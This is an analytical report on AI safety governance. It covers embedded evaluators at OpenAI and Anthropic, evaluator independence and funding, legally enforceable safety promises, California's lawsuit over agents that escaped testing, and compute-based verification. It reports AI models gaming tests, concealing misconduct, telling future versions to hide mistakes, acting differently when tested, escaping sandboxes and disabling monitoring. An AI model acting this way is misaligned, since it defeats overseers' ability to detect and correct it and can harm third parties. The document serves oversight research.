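| Condition | Anthropic and Faculty, September 2026 | OpenAI and its four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have other business together | METR takes no payment for assessments; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Different viewpoints | One partner at first; Anthropic may add others and was in talks with METR | Four organisations, mostly with separate tasks |
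| Transparency | Evaluators can report incidents, but the rules on how were unsettled | Apollo will publish two reports and may explain how redactions affect them; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Anthropic wants pooled or government funding eventually | OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it controls further access |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Selected models, records and staff |

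Anthropic promised more than OpenAI delivered, but its promise is much less specific. Its first partner, Accenture, also may not be independent, because the two companies sell AI services together, combining Accenture's industry expertise with Claude in areas such as finance, health and government. Accenture therefore seems to fail the letter's first condition, unless this business is too small to count as significant.

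Goodfire is a less obvious problem. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. Turning down that much money is a costly signal of independence. But the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Companies need that kind of help, but outsiders learn little from it beyond the findings Goodfire publishes.

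### What Apollo may see and publish

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. The summer pilot had two people for three weeks, or about one and a half person-months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo did not say when the work would begin. If it began on the day of the announcement, it would end in mid-March 2027.

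Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. training did not encourage them to subvert human control;
2. demanding tests do not provoke them into subversion;
3. they have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
4. monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

To check these, Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, which Apollo can query directly. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically impractical, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad. This last rule is hard to enforce from outside because only OpenAI will know for certain why it withheld something.

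Apollo can speak freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to approach Apollo on those terms.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is better than the summer pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

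Apollo may not publish information from its conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training, and Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to whether this happened. If OpenAI confirms it, readers learn about the gap. A denial would be a false formal statement, which is serious, and the employee who reported the gap would recognise the lie. If OpenAI declines to comment, readers learn that Apollo asked about something and got no answer.

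A refusal is stronger evidence of dishonesty when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose readers start with a 70% belief that Alder is honest. If honest companies refuse one request in five, to protect secrets, and dishonest ones refuse four in five, a refusal should lower that belief to about 37%. If honest companies refuse three in five, the belief should fall only to about 64%. Refusals are therefore much less informative when a company often cites confidentiality. Apollo could make them more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

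### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers doubt that OpenAI's new AI safety program will be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers conversations with staff important because they alert an evaluator to things it didn't know to look for.

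Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He wants auditors to have the access that employees have, rather than that of contractors hired for a specific job. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but he knows from his work with METR what evaluators need. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning the much stronger pledge of 12 September. He is still glad that OpenAI made the agreements, since nobody forced it to choose credible partners and give them worthwhile questions.

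OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can use a set process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its key safety claims.

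The critics are right about the wording, because almost any employee can message a colleague without asking for approval and Apollo's researchers can't. OpenAI is right that this is a first phase, and its announcement offered only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Since Altman gave no date, OpenAI could still keep his promise later. But a promise with no deadline is weak because it is hard to break, and the Accord had the same problem in its first two months.

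The limit on scope probably matters more than Slack. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed in advance on the claims, models and periods that Apollo will assess. Suppose Alder has ten large training projects and its evaluators can examine three. If Alder picks the three, it can cheat in any of the other seven without risk from the evaluators. If the evaluators pick three at random, without warning, any project in which Alder cheats has a 30% chance of being examined. If they pick again every quarter, a breach that lasts a year has a 76% chance of being in a project they examine. The evaluators do the same amount of work in each case, but they deter Alder only if they choose which projects to examine.

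METR's agreement is a small step in this direction. It covers only one training run, but within that run METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for next.

### Who pays the evaluators

Accountants have long had this problem, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half for auditing and the rest for other services, such as consulting. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

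Andersen earned more than $8 billion a year worldwide, and Enron supplied well under 1% of that, so the firm could easily have survived losing Enron as a client. But the partners who handled the account, and those who hoped to sell Enron more consulting, had far more to lose. A large evaluator is therefore not automatically safe from pressure.

Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building independent evaluation capacity. Accenture's press release, reproduced in Investing News Network's *Accenture and Anthropic Partner to Build Team of Embedded Evaluators at Anthropic*, uses the broader term "AI safety", so some of the money might go to other safety work. Even if Anthropic paid its entire share to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture doesn't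 need the money, but its consultants also sell services built on Claude, much as Andersen's sold consulting to Enron. That business gives outsiders less reason to trust favorable findings from Faculty, although nothing suggests that Faculty would hide a bad result.

Small evaluators have the opposite problem. An evaluator that receives $12 million of its $20 million budget from Alder would have to dismiss most of its staff if Alder left. Everyone there would know this, so Alder wouldn't need to make any threat.

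METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still doubt its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report, says that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Developers also give METR access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing them, even though it pays METR nothing.

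Anthropic acknowledges its present arrangement is unsatisfactory. It is paying Accenture because it considers the work important and urgent, but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. METR would take part at its own expense if its talks with Anthropic succeed.

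In a pooled scheme, each developer pays into a common fund, and the fund pays the evaluators. If Alder and four other developers each paid $40 million a year, the fund could support $200 million of work a year. Alder couldn't cut off its evaluator's income after a quarrel, and even if Alder left the fund, 80% of the money would remain. But the fund solves only part of the problem if Alder can still choose its evaluator, because evaluators would then compete to please Alder. A separate body would have to assign the evaluators, and it would need protection from the developers that fund it.

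Government funding removes the companies' influence over evaluators but gives politicians influence instead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. Having several evaluators and several funders would make it harder for a hostile company or administration to silence them all.

Evaluators need access under any funding scheme, and a developer that pays its full share into a pool could still refuse to renew an evaluator's building pass.

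### The fear of leaks

Reuters has reported that companies worry evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. Evaluators learn the most, and so are most useful to the public, when they compare several developers, but working with several also adds to this worry. METR has seen non-public information from four developers, and Accenture is free to work for Anthropic's competitors.

Companies already face a similar risk from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had previously worked at OpenAI. A few dozen evaluators would add little to the number of people who know a large developer's secrets and might take them elsewhere. But a developer can choose its employees, offer them shares and sue them, while an evaluator who feared a lawsuit might hesitate to report a breach. The letter's fourth condition is reasonable protection against retaliatory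 litigation, which would still allow a company to sue someone who sold its secrets.

OpenAI reduced the risk in the summer pilot by keeping devices on the premises and accompanying the visitors. Keeping the devices on site did little harm to the evaluation, since a researcher can read code as well on one laptop as another. Escorts do more harm if they prevent staff from speaking to the visitors in private. A developer could keep the rule about devices and let visitors move around without an escort.

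An evaluator could also assign separate teams to rival companies and bar each team's members from working for a competitor for, say, a year afterwards. That would protect design secrets while letting the evaluator's leaders compare the teams' conclusions. But it would be expensive, because few people can do this work and each could serve only one client at a time.

### What tests can prove

Even an evaluator with ideal terms can report only what its methods can find. Most evaluations are behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks and watch what it does. The results can depend heavily on how the evaluator interprets that behaviour. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment,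 and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
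| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion was probably right, but those scores came from OpenAI itself.

A more general difficulty is that tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but if the developer gives the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. If 1,000 tests reveal no misbehaviour, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to 3,000 incidents in a million tasks.

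Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use, but it may not. UA.News notes that earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

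GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Distinguishing such a model from one that behaves well takes deep access to internal systems, and METR says that a traditional test before release cannot do it.

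Of Apollo's four claims, only the second is mainly about behaviour in tests. Apollo needs the training data and the record of what training rewarded to assess the first claim. To assess the third, it needs logs from the model's everyday use inside OpenAI, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested. The fourth depends on whether the chain of thought is still readable. An evaluator who could only question the finished model would learn something about the second claim but very little about the others.

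OpenAI found one problem of this kind in its own training records. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users. An outsider with access only to the released model might never have discovered this.

John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gives a further reason to open the training data, according to TecnoAndroid. Some tests check whether a model resists being shut down. A model might pass because it accepts being shut down, or because the developer trained it to do well on that test. Only someone with access to the training data can tell which.

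## Promises that courts and regulators can enforce

Apollo can inspect OpenAI's training records only because OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI can let the agreement lapse. A promise is harder to abandon when someone outside the company can take the company to court for breaking it. Developers' promises have become enforceable in this way through the companies' legal structure, laws that make a developer follow its own published policy, and the much older law against misleading the public.

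### Writing the promise into the company

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of people the company affects. Only stockholders can sue directors who fail to do so, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An investor who sued to enforce a promise to pause would be asking the company to make less money, so this right does little for the public.

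Anthropic added a further safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and the number it could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic also has to notify the trustees before it takes certain steps that could significantly change the business.

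The Trust can choose directors who could order Anthropic to delay a model, but it can't order a delay itself. If Alder's directors owned a lot of its shares, they would receive part of G, the gain from breaking a promise. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to pick directors who would break a promise for that gain. But the directors they pick also owe duties to stockholders, and the arrangement doesn't oblige them to keep any particular safety promise.

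Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but neither represents the public. The trustees can agree on changes with the board or with the other stockholders. A supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. The Trust is therefore weakest in the situation where the public would need it most, when almost all the investors want to go ahead and only the trustees object.

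OpenAI's promises have public enforcers. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could complicate the plan or even stop it, because OpenAI has its headquarters in one state and its legal home in the other, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) explained. They let it go ahead that October in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, goes through them one by one. The main ones are:

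- the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them;
- on safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' profits;
- the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release;
- the committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board;
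- the company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to these terms, and OpenAI can't rewrite its agreements with them the way Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of what the agreements protect is easier to change. For example, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to alter its mission, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents. The notice doesn't let an attorney general block the change, but it may allow enough time to ask a court to step in.

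The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models were delayed or why, but actual delays are better evidence than a clause permitting them.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so almost the same people were on both sides when the company needed the nonprofit's approval. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the nonprofit about $10 billion on paper. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable interest.

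Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. This charge is hard to prove because a bad outcome doesn't show that the directors were considering profits, and outsiders can't see their reasoning. In the compliance condition, p, the chance of detection, is close to zero for a duty of this kind. The duty to appoint a second independent director is far less important, but anyone can check it.

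Selling shares to the public would bring in many more owners who expect a profit. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement before that happens.

### California's law on published policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalizes companies that break their own safety policies. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

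A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it protects the model's weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own precautions, but it must then follow the framework. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

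SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

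A developer that wants to escape a commitment in its framework can still change the framework. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. If a pause would cost Alder $300 million, Alder could drop the clause that requires it, continue training the next day, and publish its reasons later that month. SB 53 raises L, the loss from breaking a promise, but barely raises the loss from rewriting one.

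The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against a model going rogue if its hacking ability posed a high risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

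A company that writes its own rule can benefit from writing it vaguely. A court interpreting a statute can look at what legislators intended, but the best evidence of what a company's framework was meant to require comes from the company accused of breaking it. SB 53 would work better if the state or an outside reviewer could tell a developer to clarify a vague clause before anyone needed to rely on it.

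### When enforceable promises shrink

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework for SB 53. It describes itself as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

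Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down, and gives examples:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a critical level of capability | Stop further development | No equivalent promise |
| Outside evaluators | Work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | The company "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly about models released to others |

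OpenAI may not be free to choose the last difference, because SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use. The other two are lawful choices. OpenAI has kept its stronger promises, but breaking them no longer clearly exposes it to a penalty under SB 53.

A company would do this because enforcement can make a promise cost more than it earns. Suppose that a promise to stop training at some dangerous threshold would earn Alder goodwill worth $30 million. Alder thinks there is a 20% chance that it will one day have to stop, and stopping would cost $300 million. If it could break the promise at that point and lose only $100 million from bad publicity, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million and is worth making. If a court would enforce the promise, the expected cost is $60 million, so Alder leaves it out.

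In this example, Alder drops a promise it planned to break, so the public loses less than it seems to. The promises that remain should also be more believable. But a sincere company might leave out a clause too, if it feared that a judge would read it more strictly than its engineers intended.

A law can limit how far companies shrink their promises by setting a minimum. SB 53 sets a minimum for the subjects a framework must cover but does little to set one for what the company promises about them. A legislature could, for example, require every framework to include a condition for halting development and let the company choose the condition. Companies would then compete less on how little they promise.

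### Auditors, and the European code

An attorney general has to learn of a breach before punishing it, and SB 53 relies on the company's own reports, its staff and incidents too large to hide for that information. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would show the state whether a developer follows its framework. But the company would write the standard that the auditor applies, as under the White House Accord.

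Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The legal defence in SB 813 would have rewarded good conduct directly. If certification saved Alder $100 million a year in expected lawsuit costs, losing it would add $100 million a year to L. But developers would look for the body most likely to certify them, so the state would have to be willing to revoke its approval of lenient ones.

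Companies have less to fear from strict rules if the rules also bind their rivals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would write California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, a mix of "recent and pending" state laws, into national law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had just put forward their own bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. A company that already has to obey California's law gives up little by supporting a national version. A national law would still help with the commitment problem, since Alder could stop worrying that Birch had settled in a more permissive state.

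Unlike SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The binding duties are in the EU's AI Act, and the code, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet them. Signatories to its safety chapter write a framework, follow it, and send the AI Office the full version along with reports on their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and has to persuade the AI Office in some other way that it does.

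This makes it harder for companies to avoid enforcement by promising less, because the regulator can reject a weak framework as inadequate under the Act. The public sees less than the regulator does, since companies publish only a summary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose too. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

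### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the company, in San Francisco Superior Court. His allegations are untested, and no court has yet ruled on them. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that:

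- it carried out experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage;
- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.

Bonta's main evidence against these assurances is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*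 cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The claim about misleading statements rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Unlike SB 53's ban on false statements, that law isn't limited to catastrophic risks. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the older law may fit the facts better.

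Advertising law may also cover promises that a company left out of its SB 53 framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has admitted that it was not running the monitors that read its models' reasoning during the tests that led to the attack. If a court accepted Bonta's argument, OpenAI would gain less from giving the regulator a weaker framework, because it could still be liable for advertising the stronger one.

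The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and news accounts describe the same two claims. Bonta could still invoke SB 53, since a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Even so, the suit is a poor test of whether SB 53 can make a developer follow its framework, because Bonta can also rely on a broader statute.

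The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Courts disagree about how far this doctrine extends to modern industries. California's courts accepted it against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2021 case over opioid painkillers. If only the nuisance claim succeeded, the ruling would require developers to test safely but wouldn't establish that they must keep their promises.

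CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major developers had found. He said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem since the attack, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. His examples of this effort include detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

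He has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also reached systems they should not have. That counts against OpenAI being uniquely careless, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements. If every major developer knew that models could escape from tests, a company had more reason to be careful about calling its own tests secure.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

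The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says it answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

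Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A court can compel a company to produce documents it would rather withhold, while an embedded evaluator sees only what the company agreed to show. Discovery therefore raises p, but only for conduct that someone already suspects. The public may also learn little if the parties settle before a trial.

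Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Some of Bonta's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Besides the 80 incidents, he cites its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had investigated less and published nothing would have given him much less evidence. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because companies can't choose to keep quiet, and a court could help by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty.

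Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is conducting an industry-wide investigation, as an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow describes the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

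The FTC can act against deceptive statements, but a first offence usually leads to an order, and the company is fined only if it breaks that order. The fine can be very large, but it may come years later. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating a 2012 order over its privacy promises.

### How the penalties compare with revenue

Suppose Alder has annual revenue of $40 billion and gains $400 million by breaking a promise. The table shows how many violations a court would have to find for the maximum penalties to match that gain, even if Alder were certain to be caught. It includes the law under which Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

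| Law | Maximum penalty per violation | Time Alder takes to earn it | Violations needed to reach $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes | 400 |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $10,000 | 8 seconds | 40,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 for each defendant | 2 seconds | 160,000, or 80,000 with two defendants |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion (3% of revenue) | 11 days | 1 |

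Only the European penalty could deter Alder from a single violation. At the maximum fine, Alder would keep its promise if the chance of detection were above 33%. Under SB 53 alone, the penalty for one violation could never satisfy the compliance condition, because the expected penalty (p × L) cannot exceed $1 million.

The penalty in California depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can also count a violation each time a misleading statement reached someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. ChatGPT has many more users than 240,000, though very few of them will have read what OpenAI wrote about its test environments.

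Bonta is also asking for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. Disgorgement changes the arithmetic, because a company that is caught loses G as well as L. The promise then holds when

G < p × (G + L)

Alder has $400 million to gain by breaking its promise and $1 billion to lose in other ways if caught. If it also had to return the gain, it would keep its promise when p, the chance of being caught, was above 29%, rather than 40%. If the only other loss were a $1 million fine, p would have to exceed 99.7%, because a cheat who returns the money when caught would lose almost nothing else. A court would also have to work out how much of a developer's profit came from careless testing of its models, which may be impossible to do precisely.

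The injunction could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has already promised both. If a judge ordered them, OpenAI could not drop them by revising its policy, and it would risk contempt of court if it let them lapse. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic, Google and xAI could still decide for themselves how secure a test needs to be.

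## Checking limits on AI training through chips and computing records

A court order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, and courts act only after someone has found a breach. Computing hardware could give both regulators and competitors evidence earlier, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and months of work. For example, Alder and Birch might pledge to each other that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 uses the same figure to decide which developers it covers.

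### The size of a forbidden run

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need almost 8,000 years to reach the limit. With 30,000 such chips, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost Alder $900 million. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this cluster would draw about 30 megawatts day and night. It would also need large cooling equipment and people to run it.

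The chips can be traced through a supply chain that depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

### From declaration to inspection

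Checking the pledge would take five steps:

1. Alder declares all its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors count them.
2. Alder records what the chips compute: the programs, the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals.
3. Alder commits to these records by handing over a cryptographic hash of them.
4. An inspector picks some of the records at random and repeats the computation.
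5. Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for chips that Alder did not declare.

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Alder can therefore give Birch the hash without revealing the records, but it can't alter the records afterwards without Birch noticing.

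*SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking that scientists trained the models they report, shows how the third and fourth steps fit together. The scientist divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint of the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the data used in between. The checkpoints' hashes go into a Merkle tree, which hashes them together in pairs until only one hash remains. The scientist publishes that hash. If there are 1,024 checkpoints, the scientist needs just ten other hashes to prove that any one of them belongs to the set.

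After the scientist commits to the weights, a random draw decides which segments to check, so a cheat can't prepare those segments carefully and invent the rest. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the weights the scientist committed to. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently.

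The records also have to account for all of the chips' time, because a percentage error that would be harmless at a small company could hide a complete breach at a large one. If Alder owns 3 million chips and its verified records cover 99% of their working hours over 96 days, the missing 1% equals 30,000 chips for 96 days, which is exactly enough for the forbidden run.

### What a random sample can find

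Suppose Alder secretly uses 1% of its declared chips for the run, and an inspector checks what 300 chips, chosen at random, have been doing. The chance of finding at least one that serves the hidden run is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The inspector needs 300 checks whether Alder owns 3 million chips or 30 million, as long as the hidden share is 1%. Smaller fleets are easier to police because the same number of diverted chips makes up a larger share. If Alder owned only 100,000 chips, it would have to divert 30% of them, and ten checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

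These figures assume that a check always detects a chip in the hidden run. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Checks can also flag honest chips. If one honest chip in 1,000 looks suspicious because its results don't reproduce exactly, 300 checks have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A single mismatch should therefore prompt further investigation before anyone accuses Alder of cheating.

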